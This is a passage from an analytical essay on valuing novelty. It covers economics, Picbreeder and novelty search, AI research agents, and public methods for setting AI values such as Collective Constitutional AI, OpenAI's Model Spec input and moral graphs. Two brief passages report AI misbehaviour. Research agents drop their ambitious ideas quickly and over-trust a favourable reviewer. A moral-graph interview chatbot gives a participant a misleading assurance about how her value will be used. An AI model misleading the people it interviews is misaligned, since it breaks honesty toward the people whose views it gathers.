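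More generally, economists rarely see sales near the reservation price, so they have to assume a shape for the demand curve. In the example above, the exponential curve $60e^{-(p-4)/6}$, which flattens as the price rises, also gives sales of 60 at a price of 4. It predicts sales of about 51 at a price of 5 and about 71 at a price of 3, where the straight line predicts 50 and 70. Economists could barely tell the two curves apart using shop records. But the gain under the exponential curve is 360, twice the gain under the straight line, and sales never stop completely at any price.

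The 180 also leaves out residents who want the music to survive but never buy a recording, and it gives more weight to listeners with more money to spend. The method works only after people have recognised the good and bought it, so a year before the first concert, the council would have had no sales to study. Preferences can be used to value a new good, but the valuation comes too late to help anyone decide whether to give an unfamiliar one a chance.

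### New goods as bundles of old attributes

Kelvin Lancaster's theory offers a way to value a good before it goes on sale. In *A New Approach to Consumer Theory* (1966), he argued that people want goods for their characteristics. Shoppers value a cereal for its sweetness, crunch and flavour, and a new cereal is a new combination of these. If analysts learn from existing brands how much shoppers care about each characteristic, they can predict how much shoppers will like a new cereal before anyone has tasted it.

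This is plausible for Apple Cinnamon Cheerios, since shoppers already knew about apples, cinnamon and Cheerios. It is less plausible for the town's music. Suppose an analyst marks each completed phrase out of ten for surprise and for how right it sounds. One completion gets 8 and 2, and another gets 5 and 5, so both get 10 when she adds the marks. But the players much prefer the second, because to them a surprising phrase that sounds wrong hardly counts as a completion.

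A follower of Lancaster can reply that his theory does not require adding the marks. Multiplying them gives 16 for the first completion and 25 for the second, which fits the players' judgement. Lancaster also recognised that a combination of goods can have characteristics that its parts lack. A dinner party, for example, offers something that a meal and a separate gathering do not.

These replies show that the theory can describe the music once the players have a standard, but not that anyone could have predicted it. The analyst learned from the players' judgements that she should multiply, and she couldn't have collected those judgements before the players had a standard. This is close to Raz's point that a new kind can have its own way of combining familiar qualities. Lancaster's theory works best for variations within a kind, where the old way of combining characteristics still applies.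 Many commercial products are variations of this sort, so economists can use his theory successfully most of the time even if Raz is right about the novel and opera.

### Changing one's beliefs when a new possibility appears

The council also has to decide what to expect from evenings it had never considered. Ordinary probability theory doesn't help much, because it describes how to eliminate possibilities listed at the start but not how to add new ones.

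The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed such a rule in *Reverse Bayesianism* (2013). Suppose a councillor thinks there is a 60% chance that films will be next year's most popular evening and a 40% chance that football will. She then learns about the music and gives it a 25% chance. The rule requires her to keep the old possibilities in proportion, so films fall to 45% and football to 30%, which leaves films one and a half times as likely as football, as before.

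This is reasonable if learning about the music tells her nothing about films or football. But if the musicians make up most of the football team, she should probably lower football by more. The rule also doesn't determine whether the music should get 25% or 5%, or how good an evening of it would be, because her ranking of films and football stays the same and doesn't imply where music belongs. Karni and Vierø derive the value of a new outcome from the person's preferences once she is aware of it, so their theory assumes the judgement that the council needs.

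In later work they considered people who suspect there are outcomes they can't yet describe, and who may look forward to them or fear them. Someone who looks forward to them might keep some resources free. If the council reserves 4 of its 100 hours for something unforeseen, films and football get 48 hours each, and their combined value falls by about 0.29. If a new activity as valuable as the music fills the reserved hours, it adds $\sqrt{4} = 2$. Reserving the time is therefore worthwhile if the chance of such an activity appearing is more than about one in seven. But this calculation uses the value of the music, which the council couldn't have known in advance.

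### Pictures that nobody was looking for

Picbreeder was a website where people bred pictures. Each picture came from a small neural network, a set of connected mathematical functions that took the position of a point and returned a shade or colour. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose the ones she liked, and the site made 15 more by randomly altering the networks behind her choices, sometimes adding a function or a connection. She could publish a result, and other visitors could continue breeding from it. In *The Picbreeder Experiment*, Stanley says that over 1,000 people bred almost 10,000 images in seven years.

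Visitors found recognisable cars, butterflies and apples, although most networks of this kind produce meaningless blobs. One series of choices led to a skull in 74 generations. The skull's ancestors included pictures that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish, and the people who chose them weren't trying to make one.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, asked whether a search could find such pictures again if they were set as targets. They chose six Picbreeder images and used the same software to alter the networks, but a program rather than a person chose the parents, by how closely their pictures matched the target. They ran the search 20 times for each target, with 150 pictures per generation and up to 30,000 generations per run.

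| Target | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Functions in the original network | Average functions in successful runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 6 | 19.5 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 7 | 20.3 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 10 | 18 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | 9 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | 25 | – |
| Skull | 74 | 0 | 23 | – |

Only 26 of the 120 runs succeeded, and the successful networks were about two to three times as large as the originals. A run that failed to find the skull went through up to 4.5 million pictures. The 74 generations that led to the original contained about 1,100, not counting the other series that led elsewhere.

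Woolley and Stanley tested whether the program measured similarity badly. They gave the search a network with the right structure for the simple pattern, so that it had to find only the strengths of the connections, and it succeeded in 19 of 20 runs. They also argue that a more accurate measure could make the search worse. The early ancestors of the eye looked nothing like an eye, so an accurate measure would have rejected them.

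Another objection is that Woolley and Stanley chose the targets after Picbreeder had found them. Visitors could succeed by finding any appealing picture, while each automated run had to find a particular one. Similarly, a golfer whose ball lands on a certain blade of grass is unlikely to hit the same blade again. Woolley and Stanley accept that Picbreeder found the skull only once. They reply that its real achievement was to keep producing interesting pictures, and that researchers should judge a search by that. The reply is fair, but it means that the experiment doesn't compare the two searches on the same task.

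In Picbreeder, people also made a judgement at every step. They had no final target, but they could tell a promising shape from a blob. The experiment compared people following whatever seemed interesting with a simple formula aiming for a fixed picture. These differed in both the goal and the method of judging images, so the experiment can't show which difference was more important.

### The same skull from a different search

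Kumar, Clune and colleagues later showed, in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), that a search with a target can reproduce the skull. They rearranged the Picbreeder network into regular layers, replaced its connection strengths with random ones, and trained it to match the skull point by point. They used gradient descent, the standard training method for neural networks, which repeatedly adjusts all the connection strengths to reduce the network's error. The resulting picture looked identical to the original.

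This counts against the strongest reading of the earlier experiment. Gradient descent succeeded by matching a target point by point, so having a target can't by itself explain why the evolutionary search failed. But gradient descent had help, since the layered network took its structure from the Picbreeder original. When Kumar and colleagues used the original structure without rearranging it into layers, gradient descent failed too.

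The Picbreeder network represented the skull's symmetry in its early layers and used it for both sides of the face. The trained network seemed to build the two sides separately, and symmetry appeared only in its final layer. When Kumar and colleagues varied single connections in the Picbreeder network, the mouth opened wider or an eye winked, but the picture was still a skull. Varying single connections in the trained network mostly distorted the picture.

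Kumar and colleagues suggest that the Picbreeder network was easier to vary because of the order in which its features appeared. Its ancestors became symmetrical, then came to look like faces, and later one became a skull. If this is right, a system trained to match existing works perfectly could still be a poor starting point for new ones. But the evidence comes from a few small networks, and they present their paper as a call for discussion. They don't know how much of the difference comes from having no target and how much from starting with small networks that grow. They also think training on many skulls instead of one could conceivably produce a better-organised network.

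### Rewarding novelty

Another way to search without a target, called novelty search, is to reward a program for doing something it hasn't done before. If the path that heads straight for a maze's exit is a dead end, a program that rewards a robot for getting closer to the exit will keep sending it into the dead end, while one that rewards new positions will eventually try the long way round. Woolley and Stanley report that novelty search solved mazes of this sort more often and more quickly than a search that aimed for the exit. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* concludes more generally that the more ambitious an objective is, the less useful it is to measure progress towards it.

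A novelty search still optimises a score, but the score measures how much a candidate differs from earlier ones instead of how close it is to a goal. These results therefore suggest that some objectives are much better than others at finding unexpected things. That is evidence against the claim that every objective must miss them, although people sometimes cite the results to show that optimisation can't find new kinds of things.

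Novelty is a poor measure of worth, though. A program rewarded for novelty can keep scoring well by producing endless trivial variations, and a duet can be new and still be bad. In the maze, the researchers could recognise success because they knew where the exit was.

### Language models as judges of what is interesting

In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues (2023) replaced the formula for novelty with a language model. They argue that formulas for interestingness fail because programs exploit them, whereas a language model has learned from a vast amount of human writing what people find interesting or dull.

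They tested the idea in Crafter, a simple two-dimensional version of the game Minecraft. A program had to learn as many tasks as it could from a list. The list had 15 interesting tasks, such as making a stone pickaxe, 90 dull ones, such as collecting a particular number of pieces of wood, and 1,023 that were too hard for it. When the program chose tasks at random, it learned 3 of the interesting ones. When it focused on tasks where its success rate was changing, it learned 9. When the language model GPT-3 also filtered out dull tasks, it learned 14. Including dull tasks, the program learned 4, 55 and 82 tasks in total, so avoiding dull tasks even helped it learn more of them.

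Using GPT-3, which is now several generations old, worked almost as well as giving the program the researchers' own list of interesting tasks. But the researchers had decided in advance which tasks were interesting, and collecting seven pieces of wood instead of six is obviously not a new skill. The experiment shows that a language model can apply a distinction people have already made, but it doesn't test whether the model could recognise a new kind of interesting task before people did.

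In a second version, Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4 to invent tasks for a simulated kitchen, where the number of possible tasks is unlimited. *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Cully and colleagues, 2024) extended this approach with a system in which a language model proposes a task for a simulated robot, then writes the code for the task's world and reward. A model also compares the task with the most similar earlier ones, and the system discards it if it isn't interestingly different. The robot then trains on the remaining tasks, and its successes and failures help determine what the system proposes next.

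This is the best evidence here against the idea that an AI system can only pursue the objective its designers foresaw. Faldor and colleagues didn't write the individual tasks or rewards, and a new task can build on skills the robot learned from earlier ones. Still, they chose the simulator and told the model to look for tasks that are novel and worthwhile. The model learned what counts as worthwhile from human writing, much as a music student's taste comes from the music she grew up with. But students sometimes come to like something their teachers dislike and turn out to be right, so a standard learned from existing work may still apply to something new.

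### AI agents and original research

Research is a harder test, because a good paper has to be both new and worth reading. AI agents do well at research tasks with a fixed score and have beaten human experts at some, such as making a small language model train faster. Agents have also written papers that passed peer review. One of three papers by a system called AI Scientist-v2 scored above the acceptance threshold at a workshop in 2025, and the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a paper by another system, Zochi, although people helped prepare that manuscript.

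Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) argue in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* that a paper's acceptance is weak evidence of its quality. When a leading machine learning conference had two committees review the same papers, they disagreed on roughly a quarter of them, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Developers can also submit many papers and report only the accepted ones.

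In a different test, they took the central questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running the model Claude Opus 4.8. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and access to powerful computers. The original researchers, who had spent months on the same questions, then reviewed the results.

Both authors rejected the agents' papers, giving them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had handled the engineering without help, reviewed the literature and proposed reasonable ideas that resembled the authors' own first attempts. But they tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave up on them within hours, and wrote papers about what hadn't worked. One reviewer rejected a paper despite giving it 3 out of 4 for originality, its highest mark for any quality.

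The agents also asked AI reviewers for criticism. One reviewer, a separate copy of the model that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It found many of the same faults, including hand-picked test cases, as the human experts did, but it listed the serious ones alongside minor ones. The agents mostly responded by adding qualifications. An outside AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave its opinion too much weight.

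These results don't show whether AI reviewers can recognise good research. Both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both. A better test would mix strong and weak papers on the same question and check whether the AI reviewer ranked them as the experts did.

Two papers are also a very small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They repeated one of the tests with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and saw most of the same failures. They plan to test stronger models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5, so their findings may soon be out of date.

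### Making, noticing and valuing something new

A program could produce the first broken-phrase duet without recognising that it was new. To recognise this, it would have to compare the duet with earlier music, much as OMNI-EPIC checks new tasks against earlier ones. Machines can already make such comparisons to some extent, and can draw on far more recordings than any listener could remember. But the result depends on which differences count. Nobody would call a duet a new kind of music just because it was played one note higher than usual, even though it would differ from every earlier recording.

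To establish that the duet is valuable, someone has to give a reason why its novelty is worth having. In each of these studies, people supplied the standard for judging this. Visitors to Picbreeder chose pictures that appealed to them, the designers of the Crafter test listed the interesting tasks, and the researchers who wrote the original papers graded the research. People filled this role partly because researchers need an accepted answer to check a machine against, so the studies don't show that machines can't judge value for themselves.

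Researchers could test this by training a model only on writing and recordings from before a new art form became respectable. They could then give it early examples of the form, mixed with forgotten experiments from the same years, and ask which were worth developing and why. Suppose the model regularly chose the ones that later critics admired, and did so better than critics of the time. Someone who thinks value is discovered could say that the model had found their value early, while Raz could say that it had predicted which practices people would form. On either view, a concert society would have good reason to ask the model which of its odd recordings to keep.

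## Trials in which the public or a community defines values for AI

In the studies of machine search, people recognised what was worth keeping but rarely wrote down a standard that a machine could apply elsewhere. Since 2023, AI companies and academic researchers have asked members of the public for such standards. They have had people vote on written principles and rank chatbots' answers, and in one trial they interviewed people about what they pay attention to when they choose.

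### Votes on written principles

Constitutional AI, a training method Anthropic introduced in 2022, starts with a list of principles called a constitution. A language model chooses which of two answers better fits a principle, and engineers train a chatbot on many of these choices, much as they would on choices made by human raters. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) points out that the public can read and debate a constitution more easily than thousands of raters' choices.

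Anthropic's staff originally chose the principles for its AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Liao and colleagues at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, asked the public instead. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own.

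The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, and offensive or irrelevant statements, which left 275. They counted "The AI should report illegal activity" as irrelevant because their chatbot had no way to report anything. But the person who wrote it was expressing a view about what an AI should do, and an AI agent with access to email could now act on it.

Software then sorted the voters into two opinion groups by how they had voted. Each statement received a score for "group-aware consensus", which multiplies the estimated share of each group that agrees:

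$$\text{score}(s) = P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 1}) \times P(\text{agree} \mid \text{group 2})$$

Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. Three statements might then do as follows:

| Larger group agreeing | Smaller group agreeing | All voters agreeing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 40% | 77% | 0.38 |
| 90% | 80% | 87% | 0.72 |
| 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.74 |

The cut-off in the trial was 0.723, so only the last of these would enter the constitution, although the second has slightly more support overall. Huang and colleagues set the cut-off by counting 95 separate ideas in Anthropic's existing constitution and taking the highest-scoring statements until they had 95, because they wanted the new document to be similar in length so that training would work. As with the Borda count, whether one option was included could therefore depend on the others. Another high-scoring statement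 would have displaced the lowest-scoring one on the list, even if nobody had changed their mind about it.

Voting on principles still aggregates preferences, but at a more general level. It improves on counting preferences between answers because someone who votes that an AI should be accessible to disabled people is judging how it should treat everyone, and other voters can read her proposal. However, the researchers chose the rule for combining the votes.

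*Alignment as Jurisprudence* objects that the process is a kind of majority rule. The multiplied score partly addresses this, since a statement can't succeed if either opinion group mostly rejects it. But it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. Suppose the town votes on whether an AI should recommend music by how many people listen to it, and the software divides the residents into two groups of 500, with all fifty players in one of them. If everyone except the players agrees, the score is 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, and the statement easily passes, even though the players know most about what the rule would do to their music.

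A sample may include no one from a small community. Suppose 50,000 of the roughly 260 million adults in the United States share a practice. A random sample of 1,002 adults would contain 0.2 of them on average, and more than four in five such samples would contain none. The trial also excluded people who had never read about generative AI or discussed it with family and friends, because such people had caused problems with the data in a pilot. Representative samples are therefore a poor way to find values that only a small group can recognise, though they are good for finding out what a population thinks.

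### What the public's constitution changed

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions, one from the public and one from Anthropic. About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and accessibility, and more often described what an AI should do than what it should avoid. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the model with the public's constitution explained why scientists think it was real, while the other refused to answer.

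The two models scored about equally on tests of language and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, including disability. However, human raters slightly favoured the other model on harmlessness, a difference that was barely statistically significant.

The model with the public's constitution matched Americans' political opinions slightly less well, by 2 to 3 percentage points, across groups from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often. If they are right, the participants wanted an impartial chatbot rather than one that shared their views, and training a model to copy their opinions would have missed this.

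The trial didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution. *C3AI* (2025) noted that researchers had yet to investigate how closely such models follow particular principles. The constitution gave no guidance about conflicts between principles, so the model had to resolve them. Human preferences still influenced both models, because Huang and colleagues trained them on the same human feedback about helpfulness.

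### Ratings and rankings of answers

People can find it easier to judge an answer than to write a principle. For the PRISM dataset, Kirk and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk with 21 language models, partly about values and controversial subjects. Participants saw up to four answers to their opening message and rated each from 1 to 100. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links the ratings to information about the participants, so researchers can study disagreements instead of averaging them away.

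A weakness of this method is that people can rate only the answers they see. Suppose someone tells a chatbot she is struggling with a loss. She might want a reply that draws on her faith, but if every model offers secular comfort, her ratings will show only which secular reply she liked best.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India everyday requests, each with four possible answers. The researchers had selected three of the answers to cover a range of values, which for most requests ran either from traditional to secular or from security to self-expression. Participants in every country differed widely in what they chose.

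The researchers then gave the same requests to 21 language models. In English, all of the models leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and their answers matched the preferences of only 41% of participants. When a model gave four answers to a request, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average. Standard training methods couldn't learn these preferences even from PRISM, because its answers were too alike.

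Simply asking a model for four answers that represented diverse values raised this figure from 15% to 60%. Zhang and colleagues used this technique to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by people in the same five countries. Participants explained their reasons for 44% of their choices.

This is good evidence that many earlier datasets missed preferences that people already had. But the researchers took their two main dimensions from an existing survey of world values, and say these don't cover everything people care about. Also, a model asked for diverse answers can offer only the kinds of diversity it has learned. A dataset built this way in the town might include people who prefer tradition in music and others who prefer self-expression, but no answer that explained the broken-phrase form.

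### OpenAI's public input

OpenAI's Model Spec is a document that sets out how the company's models should behave. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to check it against public opinion. About 1,000 people living in 19 countries, all able to read English, each reviewed 5 to 20 requests where it was debatable what a model should do. They ranked four answers to each request and explained their rankings.

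OpenAI compared people's rankings with those of its own model, GPT-5 Thinking, which it had told to apply the Model Spec. People agreed with the model about 80% of the time. They disagreed most about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure doesn't show that the public agreed with the text of the Model Spec, because participants were not asked to read it. OpenAI acknowledges that the ranking model had already been trained on human preference data and that this probably influenced how it interpreted the document. Some of the agreement may therefore come from that earlier training. Researchers could check by having the same model rank the answers without the Model Spec and measuring how far agreement fell.

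Researchers and models then turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred others and rejected the rest because of its principles or practical difficulties. OpenAI kept the final decision partly because participants judged single conversations, while a company must also consider what happens when millions of people use the same rule, for example to produce political propaganda. That is a fair reason, but OpenAI didn't show participants the final proposals, so they couldn't say whether it had understood their views.

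### Who writes the current documents

According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose a change to the Model Spec. Dozens of employees have written parts of it, and a group of staff from different departments approves the final version. Public criticism and feedback forms also lead to changes. Anthropic's own staff also wrote the new constitution that the company published for its Claude models in January 2026. It explains the company's reasons at length, whereas the old one listed short principles.

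The Model Spec contains a few hard rules that nobody outside OpenAI can override, such as limits on help with weapons, and many defaults that users or developers can change. It ranks instructions by authority to determine which ones a model should follow when they conflict. It also gives examples of good and bad answers. If a user asks for a business plan for a tobacco company, for example, the model should write one without first demanding an ethical justification.

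OpenAI considers whether a more intelligent model could work all this out from an instruction to be helpful and safe. It answers that intelligence can replace detailed rules in mathematics, where success has objective criteria, but doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another. Someone who believes that people discover values could object that a good enough reasoner might discover how to weigh them. OpenAI's better argument for its practice is that people can't debate or correct a rule unless somebody has written it down.

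Even with these documents, developers still train models on human preference comparisons, and those models may then interpret the documents. A company can therefore rewrite a principle and get only part of the change it wanted, because the model interprets the new wording based on what it learned from earlier raters.

### One participant's answer in the moral graph

In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman argue that voting on statements is a poor way to find out what people value. Statements that did well in the vote on Anthropic's constitution included "The AI should be fun", which gives a chatbot little guidance. The paper defines a value as a criterion that a person uses to make choices and that isn't merely a means to something else. Someone choosing a restaurant for dinner with an old friend may check that it's open and that it's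 quiet enough for an intimate conversation, but only the second criterion expresses something they value.

Moral graph elicitation begins with an interview by a chatbot built on GPT-4. The chatbot asks what a person pays attention to when making a certain kind of choice, then summarises the answer on a "values card". A trial of the procedure included 500 Americans, who matched the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant chose one of three questions, including how ChatGPT should answer a Christian girl who is considering an abortion.

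One participant replied that the girl shouldn't do it, because life is sacred and abortion is murder. The chatbot asked about a decision of her own. She said she had once thought she was pregnant in college, and would have had an abortion. She had been scared and hadn't fully considered the consequences. Her faith had since matured, and she now turned to the Bible for guidance.

The chatbot wrote a card called "Religious Adherence", which said that ChatGPT should help users adhere to their religious beliefs. The participant agreed, as long as the user was a Christian. She said that encouraging a Muslim or Buddhist to adhere to their own faith would violate hers. The chatbot assured her that the card was about her own values and wouldn't guide conversations with everyone. It asked if she was now satisfied, and she said no. It asked again, this time only about her own conversations with ChatGPT,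 and she answered, "Yes but only with fellow Christians." The chatbot then thanked her for submitting her value.

The chatbot's assurance was misleading, because the trial was meant to find values for training a model that many people would use. The card also left out her restriction. She believes that Christianity is true and other religions are false, whereas the card treats religious belief as worthy of respect no matter who holds it. The card is closer to a religious pluralist's view than to hers, though many people would find it more tolerant and a better guide for a chatbot.

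### From cards to a graph

The next step determines which values take priority. GPT-4 writes a story about a person who moves from one value to another, and participants say whether that person became wiser. In one story, someone who wants to instil discipline in a child comes to think that curiosity is a better source of achievement. If most participants who see the story agree that the person became wiser, the graph gains an arrow from discipline to curiosity for that context.

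In the religion part of the graph, participants judged "Faith-anchored personal growth" the wisest value. Under this value, ChatGPT should consider a person's own relationship with her faith and her conscience. The woman who began by saying that abortion is murder had therefore contributed to a graph that would lead ChatGPT to advise the girl to consult her own conscience.

PageRank, the algorithm Google's founders developed to rank web pages, then scores the values. An arrow counts for more if it comes from a value with strong support. For example, if an arrow leads from discipline to curiosity and another from curiosity to a third value, the support for curiosity also raises the third value's score.

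Klingefjord and colleagues say they don't want to aggregate values, because averaging would favour ordinary opinions over wise ones. But their method still aggregates judgements, since a majority vote creates each arrow and PageRank combines the arrows into a ranking. In the trial, the arrows formed one small circle, like the circular majorities in the vote on music, film and football, and the researchers ignored those arrows. They say their process cannot resolve such circles and suggest either voting or separate models for different people.

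The method may still improve on counting preferences. Klingefjord and colleagues looked at 60 conversations in which participants mentioned having or considering an abortion. The most common value among them, "Informed Autonomy", rose in the PageRank ranking as more participants' judgements came in, but fell slightly in a count of direct votes. This suggests that the method can give more influence to relevant experience without anyone choosing experts in advance. However, the participants with this experience disagreed. Their conversations produced 20 different values, and the researchers tracked only the most common one, which just 22% expressed.

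The stories may also have influenced the votes. The researchers told GPT-4 to make each change look like a gain in wisdom, and they acknowledge that a convincing story could sway people. They could test this by giving other participants an equally persuasive story in which someone moves from curiosity to discipline. If most people approved of that change too, the arrows would reflect the storytelling more than wisdom.

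Each arrow also received few votes. The 500 participants each judged three stories, and the graph has 100 arrows, so an arrow received at most 15 votes on average.

### What the approval figures establish

Most participants (89.1%) felt that the process represented them well. The researchers also showed participants their own value in the finished graph, beside one that others had judged wiser and one judged less wise, and 89% said their value's position was fair. Participants in two comparison studies, which used Polis with 300 people each, gave lower ratings on the relevant questions.

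These figures are good evidence that most participants found the process acceptable, which matters because people are more likely to tolerate rules they dislike if they think the procedure was fair. But an appendix to the paper contains the stronger claim that 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsed the wiser one ahead of their own. The question about fair positions doesn't establish this, because participants could think the positions were fair and still prefer their own value.

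The figures also don't show that the winning values were wise, or that people would like the resulting chatbot, since the researchers hadn't yet trained one. If all 500 people answered, the 11% who didn't call their value's position fair were about 55 people. This would be a minor problem if they were scattered across the population, but a more serious one if most of them shared a religion or a way of life, because the graph would then have failed one community in particular.

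Participants saw some cards written for their own question and some written for the other two, and they chose each kind about 38% of the time. Klingefjord and colleagues conclude that values on cards carry over to new situations. The result could also mean that the cards are so general that they suit almost any question, which is the fault the researchers find in written constitutions.

### Thick models of value

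Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman are among the authors of *Full-Stack Alignment*, which proposes thick models of value for AI systems and for institutions such as markets and governments. It sets three requirements for such a model:

- It should distinguish values from other influences on behaviour, such as addiction and passing fashions.
- It should represent shared values and norms, and not only what each individual wants.
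- It should record why something matters, so that people and machines can apply the value to new situations.

Preference rankings do badly on all three. A ranking may show that one group puts free speech above moderation and another does the opposite, but it leaves out the reasons they could debate, such as the search for truth or the safety of vulnerable people. It also can't show that bowing expresses respect in a certain society. An engineer who has only the ranking must treat the bow as something people happen to enjoy or as a means to private benefit.

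The paper also criticises "values as text", its name for written principles with no agreed structure. Suppose a chatbot is instructed to be helpful, and a student asks it for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving her the answers, refusing so that she learns, and explaining the ideas without giving the answers would all count as helpful. If developers add "but be safe" after an accident, they can't easily predict how the two instructions will interact. Written principles can also include slogans, which may express a considered position or just show which side someone is on.

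This criticism is convincing about short lists of principles but less so about the Model Spec, which the paper also classes as "values as text". The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority, discusses conflicts such as honesty versus warmth, and gives examples. It has a good deal of structure, though more of it concerns whose instructions take priority than why a value is worth having.

*Full-Stack Alignment* describes four ways to limit what counts as a value:

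- Restrict its subject or format, as values cards do by excluding criteria that are only a means to something else.
- Require a connection to a real practice or to situations people have faced.
- Ask whether it serves some basic function, such as helping people with different interests live together.
- Require it to improve on an earlier value, for example by correcting an omission or reconciling two values that conflict.

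The second of these is close to Raz's view that shared practices sustain many values. It would let a model record that the town's fifty players rehearse together and argue about completions, which a ranking or a slogan would not show. But it could exclude a new form of music in its first few weeks, before there was a practice to connect it to.

The paper describes the approach as "still mostly theoretical", with few implementations. Its main worked example is the moral graph. It also cites mathematical models of how agents learn norms, and work on predicting which rules people would agree to. The work on predicting rules is close to the role-based standards that Tan and colleagues favour. Nobody has yet shown that a widely used chatbot trained on a thick model behaves better than one trained on comparisons or a constitution.

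### Does the structure bring in the designers' values?

The authors compare a thick model to a grammar, which limits how people can form sentences without telling them what to say. The moral graph shows that this comparison is too generous, because its format describes a value as something a person pays attention to. That suits a musician who listens for how one phrase answers another, but not someone who believes that an act is simply forbidden. "Thou shalt not kill" is a rule about what to do, whatever else she notices. The Christian participant was asked in the interview for something behind her rule, and the resulting value left out the rule itself.

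The treatment of ideology raises a similar problem. Klingefjord and colleagues call a statement ideological if it aims to justify one social order over another, and they try to replace such statements with more personal values. By that definition, "Slavery should end" is ideological. Yet *Full-Stack Alignment* cites the rejection of slavery as moral progress that preference rankings can't represent as progress.

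A defender of the interview could reply that it doesn't discard an abolitionist's view. It asks what she pays attention to, so she could easily describe the suffering of enslaved people and her respect for them as equals, which would give a machine more to reason with than the slogan "slavery should end". But many slaveholders claimed to believe in some form of "respect everyone as an equal", while the slogan was a demand that they stop. A format that keeps the reasons but softens the demand favours people who are content with gradual change.

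Other formats also contain their designers' values. Engineers who count every click as a preference have decided that an impulse matters as much as a considered choice, and the researchers who ran the vote on Anthropic's constitution decided which statements were irrelevant. The fact that thick models aren't neutral is therefore a reason to let people challenge the format as well as the content, not a reason to go back to preferences. Researchers could give similar groups the same question in several formats, such as rankings, rules and values cards, and compare the resulting advice. If the advice differed, the choice of format would be partly determining it.

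### Communities that write their own criteria

Some projects give an existing community more control. Wikibench, which Kuo and colleagues built in 2024, lets Wikipedia's editors assemble the examples used to test AI tools that detect harmful edits. An editor labels an edit as damaging or not, and as made in good faith or not. Other editors can add their own labels, discuss the case and revise a shared label that represents the consensus. Editors can also change the label definitions and the rules for which edits to include.

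This is much closer to how the fifty players decide what counts as a good completion. Wikipedia's editors already have a practice, with policies and a history of years of argument, and they can give each other reasons. When an editor loses an argument about an edit, her label stays on record beside the consensus, so anyone testing an AI tool can see which cases the community finds hard.

STELA, a 2024 study by Bergman and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, held separate discussions with women and with Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people in the United States, groups that AI developers had often neglected. Participants discussed examples of a chatbot's answers, the researchers developed rules from what they said, and the participants then reviewed the rules. Discussion let people explain what was wrong with an answer and respond to each other, which the participants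 in the vote on Anthropic's constitution couldn't do. But the researchers chose the groups and organised the process, so the communities had less control than Wikipedia's editors.

Asking a community also raises the question of who belongs to it. Wikipedia's readers vastly outnumber its editors, and if an AI tool keeps flagging a newcomer's honest mistakes, she may leave before anyone asks for her opinion. Southeast Asian Americans have many languages and religions, so a few people in a discussion can't speak for all of them. In *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, Tzeng and Dignum (2025) note that even a single community may not reach a consensus, and that combining its values is a normative problem as well as an optimisation problem.

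A community can also treat its own dissenters badly. If the fifty players wrote criteria for an AI that judged their music, the forty who favoured surprise might leave out the ten who cared more about whether a completion sounded right. On Raz's view, both interpretations could be correct. The ten could have as little influence in a vote of the players as in a vote of the whole town. Recording their judgements separately, as Wikibench does, would preserve the disagreement, but only if the engineers didn't then train the AI on the consensus alone.

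## What happens when deployed systems pursue a metric

Few companies ask a community to write the criteria for an AI system. Most set the system to raise a score built from signals people give while using a product, such as comments, replies and thumbs-up clicks. Several of these scores have led to results that the companies' staff disliked.

Such a failure can have three causes. The score may measure what individual people want poorly. It may measure each person's wants well but combine them badly, for example by giving the loudest users the most weight. Or it may omit a value that it could not have included, perhaps because the value exists only in a group's practice. Only the third cause would be an objection in principle to building objectives from preferences. If a better survey of the same people would have revealed the problem, the failure shows only that the company measured their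 preferences badly.

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook changed how it ranked posts in its News Feed. Mosseri (2018), in *Bringing People Closer Together*, announced that Facebook would predict which posts people might want to discuss with their friends and show those posts higher. It would also rank posts from friends and family above posts from publishers. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, cited research suggesting that interacting with people is better for well-being than passively watching videos. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

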